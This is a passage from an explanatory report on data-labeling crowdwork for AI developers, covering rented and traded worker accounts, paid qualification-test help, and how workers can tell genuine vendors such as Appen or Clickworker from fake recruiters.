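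For an AI developer, the main danger of rented accounts is that the information attached to the answers is wrong. If a developer ordered Spanish recordings from people in Madrid and a tenth of the accounts were rented out to people abroad, it would pay for one accent and train its model partly on another. It would find nothing in the files to reveal the mistake. A good approval rate on a rented account would also reflect the account holder's past work, not the current user's.

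No reliable figure exists for how many accounts are traded. Berg and colleagues excluded 5 per cent of their 2017 respondents for completing the survey through several accounts or on several platforms. Some of them probably just wanted to be paid twice and were entitled to hold accounts with different companies, so the figure doesn't measure the trade.

Checks meant to catch cheating can worry honest workers. Platforms keep the exact rules secret so that cheats can't work around them, so workers have to guess, and some of their guesses cost them money. Akbar and his friends in Hyderabad lived close together but paid for separate internet connections because they were afraid that sharing one would get their accounts suspended.

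Workers pay for help that ranges from training to having someone else take a qualification test. Mohasin, a student in Kochi, saw a newspaper advert for an institute that set up Mechanical Turk accounts and taught people how to use them. He paid 1,000 rupees, about $17. It is reasonable to charge for teaching someone to use a website, but paying someone to take a qualification test gives a worker access to tasks they may not be able to do. On UHRS, the worker could soon be blocked for failing hidden gold questions, and the fee would be wasted.

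### Telling a vendor from a false recruiter

Fake recruiters exploit people's uncertainty about how hiring normally works in this industry. They may want money, identity documents or free work. Real vendors can look just as suspicious because they send unexpected messages, hide the client's name, ask for a selfie and a passport, and use AI to conduct interviews. Katya, the copywriter, at first thought Mercor was a scam.

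Checking how a request arrives is safer than judging it by how odd it seems. A worker can go to the vendor's official website without using the link in the message, and look for the job there or ask support staff. Clickworker, Appen and OneForma register workers through their own websites. An offer from a "UHRS recruiter" to add someone directly to Microsoft's system is suspicious, because Microsoft leaves registration to vendors.

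Requests for money are another warning sign. Vendors earn their income from clients and do not need to charge workers a joining fee or a deposit to release their earnings. Upwork is an exception because it charges freelancers for applications, but they pay through their Upwork account, not to a person on WhatsApp. An identity check should also start from the worker's own account on the official site. No recruiter needs a worker's password or login codes, and an offer of an "already verified" account means the account is in someone else's name.

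These checks can show that a vendor is real, but not that it has work available. Mindrift's recruits, for example, joined a real platform and still had to wait for projects.
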